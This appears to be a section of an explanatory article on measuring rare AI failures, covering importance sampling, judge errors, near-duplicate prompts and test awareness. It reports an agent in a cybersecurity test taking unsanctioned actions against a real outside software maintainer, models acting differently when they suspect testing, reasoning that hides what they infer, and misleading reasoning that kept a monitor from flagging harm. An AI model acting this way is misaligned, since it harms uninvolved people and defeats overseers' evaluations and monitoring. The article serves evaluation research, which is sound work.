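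Suppose a good proposal raises the earlier prompt's failure rate from 0.0001 to 0.2. Among 400 draws, about 80 are failures, each with a weight of 0.0005, and 320 are harmless, each with a weight of about 1.25. If the judge flags 1 harmless response in 1,000, there is a 27% chance of at least one false alarm. One false alarm adds about 0.003 (1.25/400) to the estimate, making it more than thirty times too high. Evaluators should therefore read any flagged response with a large weight, which may be a false alarm or a real failure of a kind that the proposal rarely produces.

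The proposal also makes the judge's misses much easier to find. If the judge catches 76% of failures, about 19 of the 80 will be among the 340 or so unflagged draws, and someone reading 100 of those would find five or six. Under naive sampling, they would almost certainly find none. The result applies to the target model only if the target's failures resemble the proposal's, so the readers' labels need the same importance weights as the judge's.

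Neither *A Coin Flip for Safety* nor *Know Thy Judge* tested responses from a proposal of this kind. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with naive sampling, but the same judge scored both, so close agreement doesn't show that the judge was right. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) warns that a larger calibration sample reduces random error but still relies on the assumption that the judge behaves the same way on the calibration cases as on the cases being measured. For importance sampling, the calibration sample therefore needs to include labelled responses from the proposal itself.

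### Prompts that differ from real use

Kaur lists three conditions for a safety test to predict behaviour after release. The test must have enough trials, its prompts must represent real use, and good results must extend beyond those prompts. More queries help only with the first. If the company trained its assistant to refuse the 1,000 bank-fraud prompts, for example, a perfect measurement on those prompts would be weak evidence of how it responds to others.

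The failure rate also depends on how often people send each prompt. The worst bank-fraud prompt makes up 1 in 1,000 of the test list. If it made up 1 in 100 of real requests and the other prompts kept their relative proportions, the population failure rate would be 5.5 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Evaluators who know the real proportions can reweight their results, as in importance sampling. But reweighting can't correct for a kind of prompt missing from the test, which would double the population rate if it made up 1% of real requests and failed once in 100 tries.

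Because simply rewording a prompt had a large effect even on a familiar topic, Angell and colleagues called an estimate for a single prompt "a poor proxy for deployment behavior".

### Near-copies

A test set also contains less information than its size suggests if many of its prompts are near-copies with correlated outcomes. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

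Here m is the number of prompts in each family of near-copies, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same family. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

Suppose the company writes 1,000 original prompts with the usual mix of failure rates, then makes 99 variants of each that have the same failure rate as the original. It tries each of the 100,000 prompts once. The correlation ρ between outcomes in the same family of 100 prompts is the variance of the failure rates between families divided by the total variance of a single outcome. Using the earlier figures for the pool of bank-fraud prompts, ρ is 2.54/100, or about 0.025. Even this small correlation gives a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.025, or about 3.5, so the 100,000 prompts give only as much precision as about 28,000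 independent ones. The relative error is 59% instead of 32%, the same as if the company had sent each original 100 times.

If the test produces no failures, evaluators can't estimate ρ from it. They then have to assume a value or, better, write fewer versions of more originals.

### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it. Suppose the company's payment agent recognizes 90% of test runs as tests and never misbehaves in them, but makes an unauthorized payment in 1 in 1,000 of the others. The evaluators will measure a rate of 1 in 10,000, and extra runs will only make that estimate more precise. Kaur makes the same point with information theory. If a model follows a single policy whenever it detects a test, all the trials reveal that one policy, so there is a limit to what any number of trials can show about its behaviour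 elsewhere.

If evaluators knew the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, written a, they could limit the damage:

failure rate in unsuspecting runs ≤ measured rate/(1 − a)

When a is close to 1, the limit is too loose to be useful. Evaluators have to infer a from the model's written reasoning or its answers to questions, and either may be misleading.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, faced this problem after an incident in July 2026. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains that during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions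 affecting real people or organizations in nine of the 43 runs.

To find out how readily models would repeat the behaviour, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without any connection to the internet:

1. They stopped the original transcript just before a harmful step and had the model summarize its work so far, as agents routinely do in long tasks.
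2. They removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then added between 0 and 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider.
3. They let a model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator produced the results of its actions.
4. They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 times per model, and counted the runs in which the model continued the attack.
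5. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

Across ten models, 42% of runs continued the attack. Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, but in 3 of 25 when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack. These rates apply from a point late in a run that had already gone wrong, so evaluators would have to multiply them by the chance of reaching that point, as in multilevel splitting, to get a failure rate for whole runs.

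Asking the questions took far fewer resources than doing the runs, but the answers predicted the models' behaviour poorly. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people.

### What the newer models said

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios, with two to five runs of each. The table shows how often a model reached the final stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated.

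| Model | Runs | Reached the final stage | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | under 10% |

Suspicion can bias these rates in either direction. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely than it would outside the test, which could have raised GPT-6 Astra's rate. A model that thinks its conduct is being tested may hold back. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a conduct test in only 2% of runs, so by the formula above, suspicion could have lowered its rate by only about one percentage point. But when asked afterwards what the test was for, it answered that the test was about its conduct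 45% of the time, so its reasoning may not have shown everything it could infer.

The newer Anthropic models attacked much less and suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. More runs of the same scenarios wouldn't settle which explanation is right.

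Another reason for caution about the zeros in the table is that when GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of its task. Its attack rate could be higher where those obstacles are smaller.

Some evidence suggests that test awareness need not be a large problem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026) produced test runs that models could not reliably tell from real deployment data. If a model can't tell the difference, it can't behave differently in tests on that basis. This result supports building realistic tests, but it doesn't show that awareness has little effect once a model suspects it is being tested.

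Models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that this happens in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. If an agent failed in 5% of such runs, those failures alone would produce a failure rate of nearly 4 in 10,000. Evaluators who discard every failure in which the model called its surroundings simulated would exclude those cases. Järviniemi and colleagues advise counting such failures as important evidence.

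The model's explanations can also mislead the judge. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitoring system would reportedly have been unlikely to flag Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate.
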